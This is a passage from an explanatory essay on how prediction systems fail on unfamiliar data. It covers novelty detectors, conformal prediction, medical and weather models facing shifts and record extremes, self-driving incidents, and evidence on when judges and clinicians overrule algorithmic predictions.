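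By 2025 researchers had dozens of such scores, but none was best overall. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) compared many of them on convolutional networks and the newer vision transformers, using several training methods and new images at three degrees of unfamiliarity. On convolutional networks, scores based on the top class's lead did best when the new images were close to the training data, while scores based on the geometry of the features became more competitive as the images became less familiar. A different group of scores led on vision transformers. An engineer who doesn't know what kind of novelty to expect therefore can't tell from past rankings which detector to install. The paper partly addresses this problem with a method that measures the geometry of a network's features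 on its training data and recommends a shortlist of detectors. When the method was carried over to a second convolutional design, the shortlist's shortfall from the best possible choice was 55% to 80% smaller than that of the best single fixed detector.

### Practising on strange inputs

Engineers can also train a network to give low confidence on unfamiliar inputs. Hein and his co-authors filled half of each training batch with noise images and penalised the network for rating any class as more likely than the others on them. On the ten-class photographs, this lowered the average confidence on noise from 83% to 10%, the minimum possible with ten classes, with no loss of accuracy on ordinary images. But when they searched near each noise image for the image with the highest confidence, the confidence rose to 98%. A second version, trained on the highest-confidence image near each noise image,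 kept confidence to 11% in the same search.

The protection extended to some other strange inputs, such as house numbers, on which average confidence fell from 80% to 26%. But on photographs from 100 other classes, which were much closer to the training images, it stayed at 76%. The second version still reached 99.9% confidence on noise when the noise was multiplied by a large enough factor, about 45 instead of 8. Training on strange examples had moved the overconfidence further from the training data in the directions those examples covered.

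### Why house numbers looked more likely than the training images

Nguyen and colleagues had suggested another approach, using a density model, which learns how likely an image is, whereas a classifier learns only which class is likely given the image. A density model might therefore give twigs and static a low probability, but when they wrote, such models could not handle large photographs.

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018), Eric Nalisnick and colleagues tested improved density models, which estimate how likely an input is. They trained one on small photographs of animals and vehicles and then gave it photographs of house numbers. The model assigned a higher likelihood to the house numbers than to the photographs it was trained on. The difference was large, about one bit for each of the 3,072 colour values in an image.

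A coin that lands heads 60% of the time shows how this can happen. The single most probable record of 1,000 tosses is 1,000 heads, because each toss is more likely to land heads than tails. Yet nobody would believe that this coin produced such a record, because its records almost always contain about 600 heads. There are so many records of that kind that together they have nearly all the probability, although each one is less likely than 1,000 heads. House-number photographs resemble the record of 1,000 heads. They are smoother and vary less than the photographs of animals and vehicles, and their pixel values lie near the middle of the training images' range, where the model's density is high.

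A density model can therefore be fairly accurate about its training data and still detect novel inputs poorly. Later researchers largely removed this error by correcting the scores for how simple an image is, but only after someone had found it.

### Predictors whose confidence fades with distance

Whether confidence grows far from the training data depends on the network's design. In a radial basis function network, it falls. The network scores each class by how close an input is to stored training examples, and an example's influence shrinks rapidly with distance. Far from all the examples, every score is near zero, so softmax gives every class about the same probability. Hein and colleagues calculated that with ten classes, a standard rate of shrinkage and weights that differ between classes by 100 in total, every class probability lies between 9% and 11% once the nearest training example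 is 2.6 units away.

Gaussian processes, an older statistical method for predicting numbers, also give more uncertain predictions far from the data. The engineer chooses a length over which the unknown function is likely to change noticeably. The closer an observation is to a new point, relative to this length, the more it reduces the uncertainty there. With a length of 1 and a single exact observation, the uncertainty is 10% of its starting value at a distance of 0.1, 80% at a distance of 1 and practically 100% at a distance of 3.

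That uncertainty depends on the length the engineer chose. If the engineer had set it to 10, the uncertainty at a distance of 3 would be only 29% of its starting value, and the engineer could not have told from the observation which length was right. The standard calculation also becomes slow with many examples, because doubling their number multiplies the work by eight. Distance between raw pixels is a poor guide to whether two photographs show the same thing. Engineers can apply a Gaussian process to a network's features instead, but an unfamiliar object's features may be close to those of familiar objects, as the beetle's were.

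### Asking several networks

An ensemble is a group of networks trained separately on the same task, each starting from different random weights. In 2016, Balaji Lakshminarayanan and colleagues popularised ensembles as a way to measure uncertainty. The ensemble's probability for each class is the average of the networks' probabilities. The networks agree where the training examples determine the answer and may disagree elsewhere, so their disagreement is a rough measure of epistemic uncertainty. If two networks are each 99% confident in different classes, the average for each of those classes is about 50%.

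Far from the training data, each network in an ensemble tends to give some class high confidence, so the ensemble looks uncertain only if its members choose different classes. If five networks each chose independently and at random between two classes, they would all agree one time in sixteen. In practice their choices are not independent, because networks trained on the same examples can share the same shortcuts. Nguyen's team evolved images to fool three networks of different designs at once, and the networks' average confidence still reached 90% for 231 of the 1,000 classes.

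Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, compared ensembles, temperature scaling and several other methods on increasingly unfamiliar inputs. They blurred, darkened or otherwise degraded photographs at five levels of severity, and ran similar tests on text and records of advertising clicks. As the shift grew, accuracy fell and every method's uncertainty estimates became less reliable. Good calibration on familiar data was a poor guide to calibration after a shift. For example, temperature scaling worked well on the original test data but did much worse than other methods on strongly degraded images. Ensembles were usually the most reliable, often with as few as five networks, but they also became overconfident as the images got worse.

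### A guarantee that depends on the source

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and others developed from the 1990s, comes with a mathematical guarantee. Suppose a hospital wants its program to produce lists of possible diagnoses that include the right one 90% of the time. An engineer takes 99 patients whose records were held back from training and gives each a strangeness score, such as 100% minus the probability the program assigned to the true diagnosis. If the 90th smallest score is 70%, the program then lists every diagnosis with a probability of at least 30% for each new patient.

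If the new patient comes from the same source as the other 99, her score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the order. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, and in that case the true diagnosis is on the list. This guarantee holds even if the program is badly calibrated, although a bad program will produce long lists.

The assumption that the new case could have come anywhere in the order is called exchangeability, and it no longer holds after a shift. The 90% is also an average over all patients, so the rate for a small group can be much lower. In 2019 Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues showed that reweighting the held-back cases can restore the guarantee after a shift. As with error rates, this works only for known changes in the mix of familiar cases.

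### What a novelty detector can and cannot learn

Every detector described so far fails in some cases. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), Zhen Fang and colleagues asked whether a better one could avoid this. Their learner is trained only on familiar examples. It succeeds only if, given enough of them, it comes close to the best achievable performance, whatever the unfamiliar cases turn out to be.

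Fang and colleagues proved that learning to detect unfamiliar inputs reliably is impossible when familiar and unfamiliar cases can look alike. A blurry photograph, for instance, might show either a known stonefly or a species new to the classifier. Whether to flag it depends on how common the new species is, but the training photographs would be the same for a stream full of the new species and a stream with none. The learner must treat both streams the same way, so it will be wrong in at least one. Even clear separation between familiar and unfamiliar cases isn't always enough, because a family of rules with limited complexity can't separate them in every possible situation. They also found conditions under which learning is possible, for example when there are only finitely many possible inputs and the rules are flexible enough. As with the theorems on distribution shift, success depends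 on facts about the unfamiliar cases that the training data do not contain.

Yucen Lily Li and colleagues made a different objection in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025). Scores based on confidence measure how uncertain the label is, and scores based on features measure whether the network has represented the input in an unusual way. Neither measures whether the input comes from a new source. A smudged digit from a familiar source can get a low confidence score because it could be a 1 or a 7, and a network can confidently label an unfamiliar pattern of orange on blue a starfish. They argue that larger models, ensembles and training on strange examples do not remove this mismatch.

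The objection is strongest if the goal is to establish where an input came from. The plain probabilities are better at showing whether an answer is wrong, which is what someone deciding whether to rely on it wants to know. In the comparison by Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, simple scores based on these probabilities were the best at picking out a network's mistakes on familiar kinds of image.

A prediction system can be right about an unfamiliar input and wrong about a familiar one. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a car designed to read traffic signs in Europe. The car may meet a Chinese sign, which is outside its intended area of use, or a rare European sign that appeared in only a few training images. It may also misread a sign that was in its training data because the training procedure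 never learned it properly. Even a perfect novelty detector would miss that error, since the sign is not new.

### Robots that can cope with some surprises

The opposite problem, a false alarm about something new but harmless, matters in robotics. In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) describe a warning system they built for robots that learn tasks by imitating people. They note that a pure novelty detector raises the alarm in any new situation, even one the robot can handle. One such detector in their tests raised false alarms in 76% of the runs that succeeded.

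Their system therefore raises an alarm only if two signs of trouble both persist over a short period. The first is an unfamiliar scene. One small network with fixed random weights processes what the robot sees, and a second network learns to copy its output during successful runs. The copying error is larger on new scenes, so it measures novelty. The second sign is that the robot's controller has no clear plan. To check this, the system has the controller generate many possible next movements and looks for ones that are scattered rather than in a few clear groups, such as passing an obstacle on the left or on the right.

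Römer and colleagues tested the system on three simulated tasks and two real ones (folding a rope into a pretzel shape and pushing a chair). They changed the sizes or starting positions of objects to cause failures. On average the system caught 91% of failed runs, typically less than a third of the way through the time allowed, and wrongly flagged 35% of successful ones. An alarm that needed only one of the two signs caught every failure but also went off in 95% of successful runs. The researchers chose the type of threshold and the length of the waiting period based on results from these same tasks, so the system could do worse on a new one.

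They set the alarm's thresholds by conformal prediction, using 50 successful runs for each simulated task and 10 for each real one. This guarantees a limit only on false alarms, in runs similar to those used to set the thresholds. It doesn't guarantee that the alarm will catch any share of failures, because that would require examples of failure. The guarantee also doesn't cover the type of threshold that produced the 91% figure. With a type it does cover, the system caught 72% of failures and raised no alarm in 84% of successful runs.

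Whether 91% and 65% are good enough depends on how often the robot fails. If it would fail in 100 of 1,000 runs, the system would stop 91 of those failures. It would also interrupt 315 of the 900 runs that would have succeeded, so more than three in four alarms would be false.

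## How far accuracy falls in new hospitals, storms and streets, from 2014 on

An alarm is more useful the more often the prediction system it monitors fails, but engineers rarely know the failure rate before they use the system somewhere new. Since 2014, researchers have measured how much accuracy these systems lose in new conditions. The losses ranged from almost nothing to nearly all of a system's advantage over guessing.

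### Google's flu estimates

In 2008 Google began to estimate flu levels in the United States from people's searches. The official figures come from doctors' reports to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and appear about two weeks late, while searches are available at once. Google's engineers compared 50 million search terms with only 1,152 official data points and kept the 45 terms that tracked flu best. With so many candidates, some were bound to fit by coincidence. The engineers had to remove searches about high-school basketball, which has the same season as flu.

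Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu levels from searches, missed the start of the swine flu pandemic in spring 2009, outside the usual flu season. Google then revised the program. In *The Parable of Google Flu* (2014), David Lazer and three colleagues reported that its estimates had been too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. A simple forecast from the CDC's delayed figures had an average error about a third smaller. Combining the two methods cut the program's error by about half, so the searches added useful information to the CDC figures.

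One likely cause was a change to Google's search page, which had begun to suggest related searches. This led people to enter some flu terms more often without being any sicker. This was a concept shift, because the same number of searches now indicated less flu. Comparison with the official figures revealed the error within weeks, a check that many prediction systems lack. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015.

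### The same photographs collected twice

In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues tested how a small change in the data affects image classifiers, by rebuilding the ImageNet test set. They took photographs from the same website and period as the originals and followed the original instructions as closely as they could. The classifiers still did 11 to 14 percentage points worse on the new photographs, a loss equal to about five years of progress in the field.

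The models that scored highest on the old test set lost the least accuracy on the new one, and each extra point on the old test came with about 1.1 extra points on the new one. This suggests that the drop did not come from researchers choosing models that happened to suit the old test set, which they had been using to compare models for almost a decade. If it had, the highest-scoring models should have lost the most.

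The new pictures were probably a little harder. Both sets included only pictures that enough paid workers had matched to the right label, and when Recht's team used only those that nearly every worker had matched, the loss of accuracy disappeared. In 2020 Logan Engstrom and colleagues found that when few workers judge each picture, some difficult pictures get in by luck. Correcting for this explained all but 3.6 points of the average 11.7-point loss.

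In a 2020 study by Vaishaal Shankar, Recht and others, five people trained for the task were about equally accurate on the old and new pictures, while every model did worse on the new ones.

### When a good score at home predicts a good score elsewhere

WILDS, a benchmark of ten datasets that Pang Wei Koh, Shiori Sagawa and colleagues published in 2021, tested larger and more practical changes. A network trained to find tumours in images of lymph-node tissue from three hospitals was right 93% of the time on new images from those hospitals and 70% of the time at a new hospital, where guessing would give 50%. Retraining the network from different random starting points changed its accuracy at the new hospital by several points, an example of the underspecification that D'Amour and colleagues described. On photographs from automatic wildlife cameras, a score that counts all species equally fell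 from 47 to 31 at new camera sites. Training methods designed for distribution shift did not reliably reduce these drops.

In the same year John Miller and colleagues compared hundreds of models on old and new data and often found a nearly linear relation between the two scores. A model that scored higher on familiar data usually scored higher on unfamiliar data too. Where this holds, an engineer can choose a model by its score on familiar data, although that score will overstate its accuracy on unfamiliar data. The relation was weak for some datasets, including the tumour images.

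A few models also did much better on new data than their scores on familiar data would suggest. OpenAI's CLIP (2021), trained on 400 million captioned pictures from the web, and an older network both scored 76% on ImageNet. On sketches of the same objects, CLIP scored 60% and the older network 25%. On photographs of household objects in odd positions, they scored 72% and 33%. In 2022, Alex Fang and colleagues traced most of this advantage to the variety of CLIP's training pictures. The web has many captioned sketches, so sketches were less unusual for CLIP than for a network trained only on photographs.

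### Foreseeing the loss without labels

A hospital may have plenty of X-rays but no confirmed diagnoses with which to check a program's accuracy on its own patients. In *ODP-Bench*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) used 1,444 trained models and 29 sets of unfamiliar data to test ten methods for predicting accuracy from unlabelled inputs alone.

One of the simplest methods predicts accuracy from the model's confidence. Suppose a model gets 90% of held-back cases right, and 90% of its answers on those cases have a confidence above 60%. If only 75% of its answers at the new hospital exceed 60%, the method predicts an accuracy of 75%. Another method measures how often different models agree on the new inputs.

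Yu and colleagues scored each method by how well it ranked the models, with 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for one no better than chance, and counted anything above 0.7 as a success. Nine of the ten methods succeeded on small photographs that a computer had blurred or otherwise damaged, the kind of data earlier studies had mostly used. The confidence method scored 0.99 on Recht's new ImageNet pictures. The results were much less reliable on natural changes. No method succeeded on wildlife photographs from new camera sites. On the tumour images, the confidence method scored 0.30 and the agreement method scored −0.64, so choosing the models that agreed most would have tended to select the worse ones.

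The methods did worst when a shortcut the models had learned failed on the new cases. In a collection of celebrity portraits, most of the blond people are women, and models trained on it often label blond men as not blond, with high confidence. The confidence method relies on models being less confident when they are wrong, and it scored 0.39 on these portraits. It scored only 0.05 on chest X-rays of sick women, a group that the researchers chose because models tend to do badly on it. A hospital could use a method with a perfect score on this benchmark to choose which model to buy, but not to estimate how many patients the model would misdiagnose.

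### X-rays and sepsis alerts

Medical researchers had already seen that shortcuts can make a model look more accurate on data from the hospitals it was trained on. In 2018 John Zech and colleagues trained a model to detect pneumonia using X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health in Maryland. It gave a patient with pneumonia a higher score than a patient without it 93% of the time on held-back X-rays from the same two places, but 82% of the time on X-rays from a hospital network in Indiana.

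About 34% of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with 1% of those from Maryland. Ranking patients by where their X-ray came from would have been right 86% of the time, and networks could identify the hospital almost perfectly from the image. So some of the accuracy the networks lost in Indiana had never come from detecting pneumonia.

A better-known dispute concerns a program that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic sold the program with its medical records software, and hundreds of hospitals used it. In 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. It gave a patient with sepsis a higher score than a patient without it 63% of the time, whereas Epic had reported 76% to 83%. At the alert level the hospital used, the program raised an alarm in 18% of stays, and about one alarm in eight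 was for a patient with sepsis. It missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients who had it.

Epic replied that hospitals must adjust the program to their own patients before using it, and that the researchers had not done so. Adjusting the alert level would have changed the balance between missed cases and false alarms, but it could not have raised the 63%, which depends only on how the program ranks patients.

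The hospital's records are a more plausible explanation. Epic's developers identified sepsis partly from billing codes, while the Michigan team used clinical criteria, so the two figures measured somewhat different things. The program also depends on the data staff enter, and hospitals differ in what they record and when. Patrick Lyons and colleagues found in 2023 that its accuracy on the same measure ranged from 55% to 73% across nine hospitals in one network.

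Fahad Kamran and colleagues examined the timing of the scores at Michigan in 2024. When they counted only scores from before doctors appeared to suspect sepsis, the program did little better or worse than chance. It had apparently relied on signs of the doctors' suspicion, such as the tests they ordered. If so, the fault lay with both the records, which contained this shortcut, and the program, which learned it. Kamran's team found the problem without going to a new hospital, by considering only the information available to the program while a warning would still have been useful.

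### A forecaster that had never seen a strong cyclone

Hospitals differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell which difference caused a drop in accuracy. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* by removing one kind of event from the training data and keeping almost everything else.

FourCastNet is a neural network that takes the state of the atmosphere and predicts it six hours later. Feeding each prediction back in produces a forecast for several days. The network was trained on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. Its own design does not include the laws of physics.

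The lower the air pressure at the centre of a tropical cyclone, the stronger the storm. The researchers removed every snapshot from 1979 to 2015 in which pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals, a quarter of the data. That threshold roughly corresponds to cyclones of Category 3 to 5, the strongest three of five classes. They also made a control training set of the same size that kept all the strong cyclones. They trained five networks on each set, each from a different random starting point.

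The test used 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023, with pressures below 970 hPa. One was Hurricane Lee, whose winds rose by 85 miles per hour in a single day in 2023. Networks trained on all the data, or on the smaller control set, forecast this strengthening about a day late, but almost all of their 255 forecasts reached Category 5. The networks trained without strong cyclones predicted that Lee would first weaken and then slowly regain strength. None of their forecasts showed its pressure falling below 980 hPa within five days.

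The same happened across all 20 storms. If a forecast began while the storm was still weak, the restricted networks predicted that it would strengthen somewhat on the first day, then almost stop strengthening near the lowest pressure in their training data. If the storm's pressure had already fallen below that level, they predicted that it would weaken back towards the training range. An emergency planner would have prepared for a moderate storm, with no sign in the forecast that it was wrong.

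The restricted networks still predicted the paths of the cyclones about as well as the others did, because the large-scale winds that steer a storm are not rare. They also matched the others on weaker cyclones and on ordinary weather worldwide, so the usual tests would not have revealed the fault.

### Why storms in another ocean helped

The restricted training data did contain pressures below 988 hectopascals, in the large storms of the middle latitudes. These did not help, because the network receives the whole pattern of wind, temperature and pressure, and that pattern is different in a tropical cyclone. A tropical cyclone draws its energy from the heat that water vapour releases as it condenses, and its winds are strongest near the centre. Mid-latitude storms draw their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air, and they often combine very low pressure with modest winds.

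Sun and colleagues also removed strong cyclones from the training data one ocean at a time. Networks trained without the Western Pacific's strong cyclones, but with those from elsewhere, predicted that every Category 5 cyclone they were tested on there would strengthen, and many of their forecasts went well below 970. For three of the 13 storms, they did about as well as networks trained on all the data. Removing the North Atlantic's strong cyclones gave a similar result. This surprised the researchers because the inputs indirectly reveal location, so a network could have tied what it learned about cyclones to one ocean. Strong cyclones follow the same physics in both oceans, so their patterns are alike.

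None of this required the network to learn the physics accurately. In a real cyclone, the inward pull of the pressure difference nearly balances the outward forces on the rotating air. Within about 200 kilometres of the centre, the forecasts lacked this balance whether or not the network had trained on strong storms. Training on such storms improved the forecasts anyway, and building the balance into the network might not have had the same effect.

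The experiment covers one fairly old model, FourCastNet, and one kind of event. The researchers expect other models that learn in the same way to share the weakness, but they did not test them. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (October 2026) gives some reason for caution. Its program trained without the 96 most extreme storm periods in its records, including Hurricane Harvey, and could still generate storms in the excluded range. However, its task was easier because it received each storm's first rainfall and an instruction to produce an extreme storm. FourCastNet had to predict that the storm would become extreme without such an instruction.

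### Dubai's rain

Magnusson, Hewson and Chevallier report in *Unprecedented rainfall in the United Arab Emirates* that Dubai Airport received 144 millimetres of rain on 16 April 2024, about a year and a half's worth. The storm brought twice as much rain as any storm from that region in the training data of GraphCast, a forecasting network from Google DeepMind. GraphCast still predicted it eight days ahead.

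Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation*, attribute this success to translocation, meaning that the network applied what it had learned from equally heavy or heavier rain in other parts of the world. They found no evidence that it had extrapolated from Dubai's own weaker storms. This fits the cyclone experiment, where strong storms in one ocean had stood in for those in another.

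An event can therefore be unprecedented for everyone who lives through it and still fall within the range of a global model's training data. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026) makes the same distinction about the label "record-breaking". A local official cannot tell from local records whether a coming event will fall within the range of the model's training data.

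### Record heat, cold and wind

Single storms cannot show how often learned models fail on extremes. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) found the highest and lowest values from 1979 to 2017 for each place on land in each calendar month, then collected the cases in 2020 that went beyond them. This gave 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, with many neighbouring places counted separately for the same event.

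They compared three learned models, including GraphCast, with the main physics-based model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. Over all weather, most of the learned models were more accurate. For record-breaking events, the physics-based model had smaller errors at almost every forecast range, especially in the first five days. The learned models predicted too few records, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which a record was broken. In a statement from the University of Geneva, Zhongwei Zhang compared this to an "implicit ceiling" at the extremes of the past. The learned models also tended to be wrong about the same events, so agreement among them would have been a poor sign of accuracy.

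A forecast can fall short in this way even when the model extrapolates well. Suppose the local heat record is 40 degrees and tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be 36, 39 or 42. A model trained to minimise squared error should predict the average, 39. If the temperature reaches 42 and breaks the record, the forecast will be three degrees too low, even though 39 was the best single prediction by that measure. A physics-based model simulates one possible future, so it will sometimes predict 42.

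Scoring only the days on which a record was set makes the comparison harder still, because a forecaster who predicted a record every day would score very well. Zhang and colleagues, aware of this problem, also scored the days on which a model had predicted a record, and got the same result. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that the physics-based model tended to score better when only observed extremes were counted, while the learned models generally scored better when false alarms were counted too. The learned models' errors were mostly missed records, and the physics-based model's were mostly false alarms. Most of the difference came from calibration, and little from the ability to tell record days from other days.

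### Forecasts that give a range

The fairer test uses models that produce a set of possible forecasts, called an ensemble, so that a forecaster can count how many of them break the record. Two studies in October 2026 made this comparison for 2022. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared ensembles from two learned models with the European Centre's physics-based ensemble. Between 39% and 45% of heat records were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, compared with between 9% and 21% for the learned ensembles.

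Weather services usually correct their physics-based forecasts statistically before issuing them. This correction reduced the share of missed records to between 9% and 16%. Much of the gap was therefore a simple bias. The learned models still did better on the Brier score, which also penalises false alarms. For forecasts three days ahead, they improved on the uncorrected ensemble by 21% and 24%, compared with 14% for the corrected ensemble.

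Wessel and colleagues counted anything above the 1979–2017 maximum as a record, but one of their learned models, WeatherNext 2, seems to have trained on data up to 2021, so some of those records may not have been new to it. In *Beyond the record*, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) used records up to 2021 and also measured the margin by which each was broken. They still found four learned ensembles better than the physics-based one for heat and cold at almost every range. As the margin increased, the learned ensembles' advantage grew for heat but shrank for wind. Changing only the dataset used as the truth could reverse the ranking of older models.

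These results are strong evidence against the claim that learned models always fail beyond the local record. They do not contradict the cyclone experiment, because a temperature that is new to Leipzig in July can still appear in the training data from somewhere warmer. Nobody removed all comparable heat from the training data, as Sun and colleagues did with strong cyclones.

For cyclones, learned ensembles are now better at predicting where a storm will go than how strong it will be. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) found that WeatherNext 2 forecast location better than the physics-based ensemble for about 90% of 41 storms in 2025. But the peak winds it predicted were too weak, and the physics-based ensemble came closer. The cause may be the training data, because ERA5 understates the strongest winds and even a model that learned perfectly from it would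 repeat the error.

### Streets

Most driving is ordinary, so whether a car can do without a driver depends on how it handles rare situations. In March 2018 a test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. American accident investigators found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software had no category for a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk. It labelled her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and discarded the record of her movement each time the label changed, so it could not tell that she was moving into the car's path. The employee who was supposed to take over had been looking at a phone. Bainbridge had warned in 1983 that people are bad at watching for events that almost never happen.

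When a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the streets and blocked traffic. Waymo explained that its cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote employee to confirm. The cars had passed more than 7,000 dark lights that day, but so many asked at once that the requests piled up. Deferring to a person works only if someone is free to respond, and a single unusual event can produce thousands of requests at once.

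*Fail2Drive* (2026) tests driving systems in a simulator, on ordinary routes and on versions of the same routes that contain something unfamiliar. This pairing ensures that a drop in performance comes from the unfamiliar element rather than from a harder road. The systems' success rate fell by an average of 22.8% on the altered routes.

Self-driving cars on public roads meet such scenes too. In 2026 Waymo recalled its driving software over how its cars handled flooded roads, and again over freeway construction zones. Such a recall usually means updating the software across the whole fleet. The builders of R1 added missing cases in the same way in the 1980s, but a driving mistake can injure someone, while R1's mistakes delayed a delivery.

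Waymo's cars nevertheless appear to crash much less often than human drivers. A 2024 study by the insurer Swiss Re, co-written by Waymo employees, compared claims over 25.3 million miles of Waymo's driving with Swiss Re's records for human drivers. Waymo's cars had nine claims for property damage and two for injury, while human drivers would have had about 78 and 26 over the same distance. The insurer's data make this comparison more independent than a company's own count, although Waymo chooses where its cars drive.

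A self-driving car can be safer than human drivers overall and still be more dangerous in strange conditions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one mile in a thousand is strange. People have 4 injury crashes per million ordinary miles and 40 per million strange ones, while the car has 1 and 400. Over a million miles at that rate, people have about 4.0 crashes and the car has 1.4. The car is ten times as dangerous as a person on strange miles but about 65% safer overall. If a wet winter made one mile in a hundred strange, the same car would have more crashes than people, about 5.0 compared with 4.4.

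### Outcomes that nobody could predict

A prediction can also fail when nothing about the case is new. In a challenge that Matthew Salganik and colleagues reported in 2020, 160 teams tried to predict six outcomes for American families when a child in each family was fifteen, including the child's school grades and whether the family had lost its home. The teams used data from a study that had followed 4,242 families since the child's birth, with nearly 13,000 facts about them up to the age of nine.

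The organisers held back some families at random, so the test and training cases came from the same source. The best entries still explained only about 20% of the variation in grades and material hardship and about 5% of the variation in the other four outcomes. A simple formula using four facts chosen by a specialist did almost as well as the best machine-learning entries.

In *The Use of Algorithms in Society* (2023), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein uses the challenge to argue that there are some things no algorithm can predict. Chance meetings and other people's choices can change a life, a mood or a moment can decide an outcome, and people hide their preferences. Algorithms may also miss sudden shocks, such as a pandemic, and private knowledge held by people on the spot. Sunstein compares algorithms to central planners, who, as the economist Friedrich Hayek argued, could not gather all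 the knowledge scattered among the people they planned for.

Only the sudden shocks in Sunstein's list are absent from the training data. A parent or teacher with private knowledge, like the broken leg in Meehl's example, could reasonably overrule the prediction. Where chance decides the outcome, they have no such advantage, and their forecast of a family's future may be as poor as the system's.

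A 6% chance of eviction may therefore be the best forecast anyone can give for a family that resembles thousands of others in the data. The restricted FourCastNet's error about Hurricane Lee was epistemic, since networks trained on the right examples largely avoided it.

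## When people overrule a prediction, field evidence from 2018 on

People who use predictions at work can usually overrule them. A judge can jail a defendant whom a program rates as safe, and a doctor can admit a patient whose risk score is low. Overruling a prediction helps if the person knows something relevant that the program lacks, like the broken leg in Meehl's story. Since about 2018, researchers have used records from courts, hospitals and welfare offices to check whether people overrule predictions in the right cases.

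### The arithmetic of overriding

Overriding a formula's yes-or-no answers improves accuracy only when the formula is wrong in more than half of the cases the expert overrides. If the formula is right in 800 of 1,000 cases and she reverses 100 answers at random, she can expect 740 correct answers. If 70 of the 100 answers she reverses were wrong, the total rises to 840.

An expert who overrules 100 answers, 40 of them wrong, has real skill, since errors are twice as common in her selection as in the whole set. But she also overrules 60 correct answers, so the total number correct falls from 800 to 780. A better formula makes her task harder. If it is right 95% of the time, she has to find cases in which errors are ten times as common as usual to break even.

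The threshold for overruling a prediction changes when one kind of mistake is worse than the other. If sending home a patient who needs treatment does nine times as much harm as admitting one who doesn't, a doctor should overrule advice to discharge whenever it has more than a 10% chance of being wrong. A sensibly cautious expert can therefore look incompetent when judged only by the number of right and wrong answers.

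### Judges deciding on bail

Soon after an arrest, an American judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. Jon Kleinberg and four colleagues (2018) compared more than 750,000 of these decisions in New York City with the predictions of a program trained on the same kind of records. The judges never saw the program's predictions, so the study did not test what happens when judges overrule them.

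This kind of comparison lacks some outcomes, because nobody knows whether a jailed defendant would have come to court. Kleinberg's team dealt with this by using differences between judges, who receive similar cases but vary in how many people they release. The team started with defendants whom lenient judges had released, since their outcomes were known. The program then chose which of them to jail until it had jailed as many as a stricter judge would, and it prevented more missed court dates than the stricter judges had. In the team's simulations, the program could cut missed court dates by up to 25% while jailing the same number of people, or jail up to 42% fewer people with no increase in missed dates. The judges had released about half of the defendants whom the program put in the riskiest 1%, and more than half of those released failed to appear.

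Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges in another American city who did see an algorithm's recommendations and could override them. When they overrode, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have, and most chose no better than at random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on accuracy and fairness. These judges seemed to make more use of relevant facts the algorithm lacked, and to overreact less to striking events. To identify such judges, a court would need records of how each judge's overrides turned out.

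Public pressure changed how often judges followed the algorithm but did little to improve their decisions. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), the same three economists found that shortly before a re-election vote, judges became much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants. The judges returned to their usual practice soon afterwards, and misconduct by released defendants hardly changed.

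Judges may also follow a recommendation because it protects them. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared bail cases in which judges did and did not receive an explicit recommendation. Recommending leniency raised the number of lenient decisions in borderline cases by 30–40%. Albright's explanation is that the advice changes the consequences a judge may face for a decision. For example, a judge who releases someone against advice may take more of the blame if that person commits a crime. If this is right, a low override rate doesn't show that judges believe the algorithm.

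### Changing an offender's risk level

Many prison and probation services rate offenders' risk with a fixed questionnaire and allow staff to change the result. *A scoping review and meta-analyses of clinical override use* (2025) covers 21 studies of eight such tools. Some of the studies separately analysed the offenders whose risk level staff had changed, which isolates the effect of the overrides. The original ratings ranked a person who reoffended above one who didn't about 67% of the time, compared with 59% after the overrides. Chance would give 50%, so the overrides removed nearly half of the tools' advantage over guessing.

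These figures may somewhat understate how well staff judged risk. Someone whom staff move to a higher risk level may get closer supervision, and if that prevents a crime, the override will look like a mistake. Even so, the review found no sign that overrides improved the predictions overall.

### When the score itself was wrong

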